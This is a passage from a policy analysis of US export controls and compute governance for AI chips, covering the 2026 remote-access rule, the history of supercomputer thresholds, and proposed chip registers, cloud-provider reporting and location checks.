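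Companies could avoid the country quotas by becoming "validated end users". BIS's guidance explained that a company with that status in a given country received its own allocation, and its chips no longer counted against the country's. Companies from the allied countries could apply for a universal version that let them build data centres anywhere outside the prohibited group, subject to vetting and security conditions, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. An exception for small orders covered about 1,700 H100s per recipient per year; Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP.

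The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade body, objected strongly to the rule. It complained that the government had written the rule without formally consulting the industry and had based it on poor data. It also called BIS's assurance that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology "simply incorrect", though its members had a commercial interest in selling more chips. The dispute is partly about whether to count buyers or sales. An exception for 1,700 chips a year would have covered most individual buyers, but the large orders that make up much of the market would have needed a licence or special status.

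In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear during that time which parts were still valid, because some restated earlier guidance.

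In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy towards China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Its two examples of chips that qualify are Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing speed and faster memory, and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so it remained under the presumption of denial.

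Applicants had to meet a long list of conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and the exporter had to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

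The new policy applied only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS still applied a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for chips at home than abroad, even though the American government can inspect a site in Malaysia far more easily.

BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

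### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one abroad, because BIS did not consider providing computing capacity over a network to be an export. BIS reached that conclusion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI because a presidential order has changed the government's vocabulary.

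#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The central provision requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says officials will review applications case by case. The requirement applies if the exporter has "knowledge" of the planned use, which in export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them, so they cannot safely avoid the rule by not asking.

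"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758,

or about 760 H100s. It takes only about 330 B200s to reach the same total. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day. They would need 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and a little over a year to reach 10²⁵, the European threshold. A Chinese developer can thus still rent enough for substantial research at one site without anyone needing a licence, but not enough to train a leading model there in a reasonable time.

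Data centres count together if they are "linked", meaning their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Suppose a Japanese cloud firm rents 400 H100s in Tokyo and another 400 in Osaka to a Chinese start-up. Together they provide about 12.7 million TPP, so the rule applies if the sites are linked. If they are separate, each provides 6.3 million and falls below the threshold. The start-up could also stay below it by renting from several unrelated firms. Separate sites are poorly suited to training one large model but adequate for answering users' queries or running many small experiments.

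BIS is not entirely clear about whether to combine different customers' computing power when applying the threshold. Its preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold if counted together but fall far below it if counted separately. Morrison Foerster's lawyers highlight the threshold and the aggregation method as points the industry should consider commenting on before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

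The rule still licenses chips, not the rental service. BIS treats a new use of a chip already abroad as a transfer, which US law can regulate. If the Japanese firm bought its chips for local customers and later wants to rent 800 of them to the Chinese start-up, the firm needs a licence before it changes their use, but the start-up does not have to apply for one. The firm needs the licence even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

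A foreign-made product with only a small share of American content ordinarily falls outside US export law. Morrison Foerster explains that this exception does not apply to these chips, so the law still covers a foreign-made server that contains them.

#### Services that were already running

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS can stop the owner of a foreign data centre from getting more chips, but it cannot easily remove the ones already there. Owners that need each new generation of Nvidia hardware therefore have a strong reason to comply, while operators content with the chips they have are harder to influence.

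Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". The cloud firms had relied on a position BIS took in 2009.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, need no licence because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption protects a large, ordinary business, but the same chips can also train a language model, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

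#### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries to China unacceptably high. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia without a licence while its local competitors have to apply.

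BIS's summary gives no minimum quantity for this requirement, whereas the minimum for data centres serving Chinese companies is 12 million TPP. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system.

#### Chips that foreign companies design

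Chinese companies can also try to have their own AI chips made by a foreign factory. To address this, a January 2025 rule presumes that advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centres unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The rule offered several ways to do so, but the November rule removes some of them, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. This change does not affect designers that BIS has approved or authorised.

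#### The end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, which it says it never enforced. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. It restored the earlier licence requirements for the country groups they had covered before 2025. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, as well as an exception for chipmakers.

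The Diffusion Rule would have capped how much computing power most countries could accumulate, even for their own companies. The November rule sets no national quotas, and outside the controlled destinations its restrictions depend mainly on which countries' companies will use the chips. It is therefore less of a burden for a French or Indian cloud firm with no Chinese customers, but it relies much more on firms knowing who their customers are and reporting this truthfully.

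### What Congress may add

Congress could soon write parts of this policy into law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that legislators moved in July 2026 to add three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and that the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that the sponsors needed only Scott's approval to attach the bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but none had done so by 4 December.

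The AI Overwatch Act, whose leading Senate supporter is the Republican Jim Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will deny licences for these chips, so the ban would mainly stop the administration from approving sales anyway. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it addresses remote access through foreign data centres. The November rule already restricts much of that access, but BIS can change a rule itself, whereas repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, for example, in a rule that took effect the day it was published, without first asking for public comment.

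The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, so cooperating would be costly for the allies. The remaining bill, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where exported chips end up.

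The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks sponsored in 2025, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to countries of concern. Nvidia, with the White House's support, persuaded Congress to drop it from that year's defence bill. The H200 policy keeps part of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

### What export licensing leaves out

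An American company that wants 100,000 H100s for a site in Texas needs no export licence, because the chips stay in the country. The chips' combined TPP is about 1.6 billion, more than 130 times the November rule's threshold. The company does not have to report the cluster to the federal government either, since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Most of the world's AI hardware is in the United States, so neither requirement applies to it.

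The new rule may not cover even Chinese customers if they rent chips inside the United States. BIS describes it as a restriction on overseas data centres, and in export law an "in-country transfer" means a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese start-up's rental of 800 H100s in Virginia therefore does not appear to require the licence that the same rental in Japan would.

Export licensing does not test what a model can do. An approved buyer may train any model unless its licence or another law forbids it, and a buyer in an allied country usually needs no approval. A domestic scheme could reuse the product codes and the total processing performance (TPP) measure from export control. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose its thresholds to limit China's access to hardware, and they cannot be used to tell whether a chip's owner is training a dangerous model.

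## Where can the line between controlled and ordinary hardware be drawn?

A government that licenses AI hardware has to distinguish dangerous quantities of it from ordinary computers. It can set a threshold for the speed of a single chip, the total capacity of a cluster or the size of a training run. American export law mostly uses chip thresholds, while Executive Order 14110 used thresholds for clusters and training runs.

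A limit on chips is the easiest to apply, because an exporter can read a chip's speed from its data sheet before the sale. But it also restricts the sale of a single chip, which is harmless on its own. Sending one H100 to China requires a licence, even though the chip would need almost 800 years at 40 per cent utilisation to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A buyer can also make up for slow chips by buying more of them. Seven of Nvidia's H20s, each just under the published limits, have a higher combined total processing performance (TPP) than an H100.

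A limit on cluster size exempts someone with one fast chip and covers someone with thousands of slow ones. It also covers large clusters used to forecast the weather or choose videos for social media users. Developers can avoid it by splitting their work between sites or owners that each stay below the limit. A cluster's size also isn't fixed when the chips are sold, since the owner can connect more machines later.

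A limit on training runs comes closest to the concern, because it exempts all hardware used for anything else. But it still covers large models with harmless uses, and it misses dangerous models that take less compute to train, which become more common as training methods improve. It also does not apply to the use of finished models. Compliance is hard to check, because an outsider could not easily tell whether a cluster of 100,000 H100s had spent a month on one run of 10²⁶ FLOP or on thousands of small experiments.

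### The supercomputer controls

The United States had the same problem with supercomputers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, recounts that until the mid-1980s exporters needed approval to send almost any computer to a communist country. In January 1985 the Commerce Department first lifted that requirement for some personal computers, including the IBM PC-XT. Manufacturers around the world were making millions of them, and officials could not track where they went.

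The most powerful machines stayed under export controls. In 1984 the United States had agreed with Japan, its main competitor, to regulate their export jointly. At first the two governments listed about ten computers by name. They didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary.

In 1991 the two governments switched to a numerical threshold based on a computer's "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated it from the hardware alone, using how fast a machine could perform various operations and adjusting for the number of bits in each. One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP a second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, traces most of the increases that followed. From 1996 on, the figures below are for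 China, Russia and other countries in the same tier.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users (from early 2000), 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

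The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, doubling roughly every ten months. Before most of that increase, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had described fixed thresholds for supercomputers as obsolete.

#### Consumer machines near the limit

When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations already exceeded it.

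Apple's Power Mac G4 is the best-known case. The slowest version, released in 1999, had a Motorola processor rated at 2,469 MTOPS, above the limit of 2,000 for military users. AMD's Athlon, a processor for ordinary PCs, also exceeded the limit, at 2,130. Civilian buyers in the countries covered by the rule needed no licence for a computer of that speed unless a government department objected after the exporter gave notice of the sale, according to the General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (1999). Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on sales in 50 countries. Apple maintained that the ban did not apply because the G4 was not for military or weapons use, as Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported. Early in 2000 the government raised the military limit to 6,500, well above the G4's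 rating.

Japan had a similar problem in April 2000, when its Trade Ministry required special permits to export Sony's PlayStation 2 games console, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Japanese newspapers compared the console's image processing with that of missile guidance systems. The law applied to exports worth more than $472 and the console cost $376, so a traveller could take one abroad freely but needed government permission to take two. Sony had already sold 1.4 million in Japan. Within days the ministry simplified the procedure, and the minister conceded that the console was "a general-purpose product", as Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) reported.

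By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991.

### A rule for choosing the threshold

Goodman and colleagues proposed that a workable threshold must meet two conditions. It must lie above the most powerful computer that governments cannot control, because a lower threshold would burden sellers without stopping buyers. It must also lie below the computing power needed for the uses that governments fear. If no threshold meets both conditions, the policy has no justification.

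The researchers based their estimate of the lower bound on how many machines of each kind companies made, how many sellers and distribution channels there were, how big the machines were and how easily owners could upgrade them. They assumed that a machine became uncontrollable about two years after launch, once its market had matured. This put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

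For the upper bound, they asked engineers and military users to name the least powerful computer that could do their work. One group of research and weapons-design tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS. A group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at 10,000 MTOPS. Some important work needed far less. For example, engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

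A valid threshold therefore existed in 1995, somewhere between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, but the researchers expected that range to close soon. They forecast that uncontrollable machines would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put both groups of tasks within everyone's reach. The computing power needed for a given task tends to fall as software improves, so only new and more demanding tasks could justify a higher threshold. The researchers recommended reviewing the threshold at least once a year.

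They also warned that the whole approach could fail if the industry moved from specialised supercomputers to "basically uncontrollable building blocks" that buyers could combine, and buyers soon began combining them.

### What the auditors found

The government relied heavily on the Stanford study when it raised its limits in 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence in the study that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study's tests were also vague. For example, the number of machines at which tracking became difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. It did not assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, because the government did not systematically collect that information. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study called uncontrollable.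 Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

In 1999 GAO complained that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", although the government was using both terms to justify higher limits. The Defense Department said manufacturers would make millions of computers able to take four or eight processors. But an industry forecast the department had used put sales in 2000 at about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 with eight.

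GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the system was "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines. Buyers had linked readily available computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. A Commerce Department committee had examined three other performance measures, and none solved this problem. But officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match the capabilities of a single high-performance machine.

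GAO's auditors still objected when the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. To justify the change, the president named ten companies that would be selling servers of about that speed early in the year. *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the auditors asked all ten and found that only Unisys was making one.

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure agreed on by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of more than 30 countries. Officials set the new limit at 0.75 "weighted teraflops" but could not document why they had chosen that figure, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, only one was still controlled under the new limit.

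GAO thought the limits no longer kept computing power from other countries. This was consistent with its objection that the government was raising them without finding out what the machines that were no longer controlled could do.

The measure can become outdated as well as the threshold. Adjusted peak performance, which replaced MTOPS, counts only operations of 64 bits or more, which suited scientific simulations. AI chips do most of their work in 16 bits or fewer, so it would have missed most of what makes them useful. TPP includes these shorter operations.

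### Gaming cards and general-purpose processors

The main limit for AI chips, a TPP of 4,800, fails the first of the Stanford study's conditions because it covers gaming cards sold in shops around the world. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in October 2022, exceeds the limit by about 10 per cent, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. BIS began controlling the card in October 2023, when it dropped the connection test.

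Nvidia responded with slower cards for China. For its next gaming card, the RTX 5090, it advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations a second, and for the Chinese RTX 5090D only 2,375. These figures count 4-bit operations and include the speedup from sparsity, so the TPP is half the advertised figure times four:

RTX 5090: 3,352 / 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 5090D: 2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750

The Chinese card was thus about 1 per cent below the limit, but a few months later new rules stopped its sale in China, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 D V2 Coming To China* reports. Nvidia then released a version with a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth at the same price of $2,299, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*.

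Gaming cards are not ideal for training large models. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for a standard H100, and lacks the H100's fast links to other chips. Controlling gaming cards denies China some computing power, but much of the burden falls on gamers.

General-purpose processors (CPUs), which run a computer's ordinary software, are also reaching the limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed more than 900 AI chip products. Three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 appeared to need a full licence for China, while 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to qualify for an expedited procedure. The D1 is a doubtful example of a CPU because Tesla designed it for training AI. The Xeons are ordinary server processors with added circuits for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. Most of the CPUs above the limits reached volume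 production only in 2024, and CSET expected their share to grow.

CSET concluded that BIS probably hadn't meant to cover CPUs. Manufacturers rarely publish the speed figure used in the TPP formula, and a company calculating it has to choose a clock speed. For example, a processor with 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle would have a TPP of about 1,990 at a base speed of 1.9 billion cycles a second, and about 3,040 at a boosted speed of 2.9 billion. If the chip has 1,000 square millimetres of logic circuits, entry 3A090 covers it only at the higher figure.

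If BIS exempted CPUs, Chinese companies could run more finished models on them and keep more of their scarce AI chips for training. To CSET's knowledge, companies that use CPUs for AI mainly use them to run finished models, and the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba has advertised Intel's Xeon CPUs for that purpose. Without an exemption, Intel could disable the matrix circuits in processors for China, but Chinese customers who feared further restrictions might switch to domestic processors. China provided 27 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2023.

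#### How fast the chip limit ages

Measured by TPP, the fastest gaming cards have improved much more slowly than computers did in the 1990s. Nvidia released the RTX 5090 in January 2025, just over two years after the RTX 4090, and its TPP is about 27 per cent higher. If TPP had risen as fast as the old supercomputer thresholds, the RTX 5090's would be more than six times the RTX 4090's. Two cards are too few to establish a trend, but the limit's difficulty with gaming cards comes less from its age than from where BIS set it, which was low enough to cover the RTX 4090, a card already on sale for a year.

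In January 2026, BIS introduced a TPP ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review of sales to China, more than four times the 2023 limit. If BIS required licences only above 21,000, it would still cover Nvidia's B200 and exempt the RTX 5090 by a wide margin, but it would also exempt the H100 and H200, which developers can use to train leading models.

The Stanford study's second condition is hard to meet with a limit on chips. In 1995 an engineer could name the least powerful computer that would do a particular job. A developer can now train the same AI model on a few fast chips or on many slower ones, spending more on electricity and networking if the chips are slower. Training a dangerous model therefore requires no minimum chip speed. It does require a minimum amount of total computation, but nobody has established what that amount is.

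### Concentrated supply and cluster thresholds

The supply of computers was concentrated in the 1990s, though supporters of hardware licensing can argue that the supply of AI chips, which depends on TSMC, is far more concentrated. GAO cites a finding from *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, that American companies and their partners overwhelmingly dominated the market for mid-range and high-end computers. The government still gave up control of machines that American companies made, largely because those companies were selling so many of them.

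Nvidia designs both the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the B200, a data-center chip, on the same Blackwell architecture. Officials can hope to track B200s because they go to a limited number of large buyers, but they can't expect to track every gaming card sold in a shop. Concentration among buyers therefore matters more than concentration among manufacturers in deciding which chips to control.

The Stanford study suggested that tracking could become difficult at several thousand machines or fewer, and even data-centre chips far exceed that number. Companies had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The H100 is also four years old, and the study assumed that a computer became uncontrollable after two. The study had little evidence for its assumptions, and AI chips are easier to find when thousands of them share a building. But owners will resell them as they upgrade,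 and the new owners may be smaller and harder to find.

The other reply is that a threshold for clusters would not cover consumer devices. The table restates three thresholds from earlier sections in terms of current products, using the products' TPP.

| Cluster threshold | RTX 5090 gaming cards | B200 data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (Scher and colleagues' treaty) | 38 | 7 |
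| 12 million TPP (BIS rule of November 2026) | 1,790 | 330 |
| 10²⁰ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic (Executive Order 14110) | 239,000 | 44,000 |

No household comes near any of these figures, so the claim is correct for individual owners. It is weaker for small organisations at the lowest threshold. A gaming café with 40 RTX 5090s would have to register under the treaty unless the definition of a cluster required fast links between the machines. The lowest threshold would also be the first to affect ordinary buyers as chips improve. The treaty's limit equals two standard servers with eight H100s each, and a single server with eight B200s already exceeds it.

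Cluster thresholds leave much more room than the supercomputer controls had. In 1995 the upper bound for a workable threshold was less than twice the lower one. Today an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, is equivalent to less than half an H100, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A government could set a threshold of several hundred or several thousand H100s without affecting consumers, and could raise it several times before it no longer covered the leading developers.

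Exporters sell chips, and the buyer decides later how to connect them. BIS wrote that it wanted the AI Diffusion Rule to regulate "large clusters" of advanced chips, but the rule did so by licensing chips and exempting small orders. A buyer could have built a large cluster by placing small orders through several companies. To catch this, BIS would have had to discover that the chips were going to the same place.

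## Can a government find out who holds the chips and what they run?

A limit on clusters works only if officials can find out where chips go after they are sold and who uses them. Officials could keep a register of owners, collect records from cloud companies, watch large sites from outside or check the location of individual chips. Each method has gaps that a determined smuggler or developer can exploit, so a government would probably need to combine several.

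### A register of chips

A register of chips would track each chip from the factory, where the manufacturer gives it a serial number. Because anyone can copy a printed number, the designer would also store a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. An inspector could then send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with its key. A correct signature would show that the response came from the genuine chip, because nobody can produce that signature without the key. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, advanced chips already have this ability, called remote attestation.

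When the firm takes delivery, it and the seller would both confirm the sale. Otherwise, a dishonest seller could name a buyer that never received the chip. The registrar would also need to find out who owns the buyer, since a smuggler can set up a new company for each order. Confirming a sale is harder for wholesalers because they can't test a chip's signature without installing the chip in a server.

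The firm then rents the chip out, perhaps to several customers in a day. To record every rental, the registrar would need an automatic link to the firm's billing system, and would collect a lot of information about people of no interest to regulators. Recording only rentals above a minimum size would avoid most of this. A few years later the firm upgrades and sells its old chips in small lots. The registrar could stop tracking chips that go to small owners, but anyone who later bought thousands of them would have to register them again.

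Eventually an owner reports the chip broken, lost or scrapped. The owner could easily hide a sale to a smuggler with a false report, so the registrar would want proof, especially if the owner reported many chips at once.

Inspectors would not have to test every chip to keep the register honest. Suppose a firm has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them. If an inspector asks to see 500 chips chosen at random from the register, each missing chip has a 5 per cent chance of being among them. The probability of finding at least one gap is about

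1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent.

If the firm has sold only ten chips, the probability falls to 40 per cent. Random audits are therefore better at exposing one large diversion than many small ones.

A refundable deposit would give owners a reason to keep their entries up to date. If the deposit were 5 per cent of the H100's launch price, repaid over five years, the registered owner would get back about $340 a year for each chip. That might persuade a legitimate firm to file its paperwork, but it is too little to deter a smuggler.

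New chips are much easier to register than those already in use. A government with influence over TSMC and the few designers it supplies could require each chip to be registered before it leaves the factory. Owners would have to report the millions of existing chips themselves. Sellers know who first bought a chip but often not who bought it later, and some older chips may lack a secure key.

Chips already in use when registration starts become less important as companies add hardware. If the world's capacity doubled in a year, the chips registered during that year would make up half of the total. But the old chips would still work, and someone who gathered enough of them could train a large model.

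### Records from cloud providers

A register of chip owners would reveal little about OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware. The cloud providers they rent from know far more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these providers as intermediaries, much as governments use banks to detect money laundering. They would verify their customers' identities, record how much computing power each one uses and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues would extend them to domestic customers who rent enough computing power to build a frontier model.

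A provider can learn a good deal without reading its customers' data. Its bills alone put an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. Someone who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days cannot get more out of them than

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in 16-bit arithmetic, even if the chips run at full speed, or twice that in 8-bit. The provider could therefore assure a regulator that this customer had not trained a model above the European threshold of 10²⁵ on those chips.

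Bills don't show whether a customer with 20,000 chips used them to train one large model or to answer users' questions. To find out, the provider would have to look at technical data, such as how busy the chips were and how much data they exchanged. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, constantly exchanging data. A finished model runs as many separate copies, each on a few dozen chips or fewer, and demand for it rises and falls during the day. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to distinguish the two and to measure how much compute each job used.

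Without access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently verify what material the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

These methods are easiest to apply to customers who aren't trying to deceive the provider. A dishonest customer could add pointless traffic between chips that are running finished models, or interrupt its training to imitate a chatbot's daily usage pattern. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. High accuracy on ordinary customers' jobs would not be evidence that a provider could catch a deceptive one. Honest work is also becoming harder to classify, because training now partly consists of inference. Developers have models generate attempts at many tasks, then reward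 the successful attempts.

A customer can also rent from several providers under different names. If ten providers each rent 1,000 chips to what looks like a separate company, each provider sees a medium-sized customer. To add up the rentals, an authority would need all ten providers' records and would have to trace who owns the companies renting the chips.

Some developers are their own providers. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself as its largest customer. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, but a regulator could not treat a company's records of its own use as independent evidence. Heim's group also expects developers to move to countries with less oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules.

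Chip sellers can check customers too. In July 2026 Nvidia more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan (Constantin, *Nvidia builds a white list*, 2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had reached China, but maintained that the company hadn't known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). Sellers can turn away suspicious buyers at the time of sale, but they can't know from that check where an approved buyer will later send the chips.

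### Watching large sites from outside

Electricity use can reveal a cluster if the cluster is large enough. The size required can be estimated from Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling. At that rate, clusters at the thresholds from earlier sections would draw the following amounts.

| Cluster | Power before cooling |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s (Scher and colleagues' treaty) | 20 kilowatts |
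| 758 H100s (BIS rule of November 2026) | 0.95 megawatts |
| 10,000 H100s (10²⁵ FLOP in a month) | 12.5 megawatts |
| 100,000 H100s (Executive Order 14110) | 125 megawatts |

Satellites can photograph a 125-megawatt site's building, electrical substation and cooling equipment, often months before the chips arrive. Analysts can estimate from the cooling equipment how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers could use. One megawatt is no more than a small factory might need, and 20 kilowatts is about what a public electric-car charger supplies. So outside observation could help to enforce the executive order's threshold but would be useless for the treaty's. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a cluster of a given capacity becomes harder to spot over time.

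Electricity use doesn't reveal what the computers are doing. A steady load for several weeks could come from a training run, but also from a cryptocurrency mine or a long series of scientific simulations. A government can demand meter readings from its own utilities but rarely from foreign ones, and an owner with gas turbines on site may not need the grid. The method is most useful for checking a register. If satellite images show a large data centre where nobody has registered any chips, inspectors can investigate that site first.

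### Checking where a chip is

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate AI chips. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Researchers instead propose timing how long a chip takes to answer a message.

#### What signal delay reveals

The check uses a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server. The landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. Since it has to go there and back, a chip that answers after *t* milliseconds can be at most

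200 × *t* / 2 kilometres

away. After a round trip of 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres. It is probably closer, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delay. The limit does assume fibre, though. Radio signals travel about 50 per cent faster, so the strict limit is 600 kilometres if the owner could use a radio link.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A smuggler could leave a small computer near the landmark to forward its messages to a chip in China, but forwarding would add delay. To fake the chip's location, the smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put it into a device near the landmark, so the check's security depends on keeping the key secret.

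Suppose the Malaysian firm keeps its chips in Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. Over a direct cable, they could reply in three or four milliseconds. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The method is less useful near the Chinese border. Nanning, a city in southern China, is only about 320 kilometres from Hanoi, so a reply that reaches a Hanoi landmark after four milliseconds could have come from China or Vietnam.

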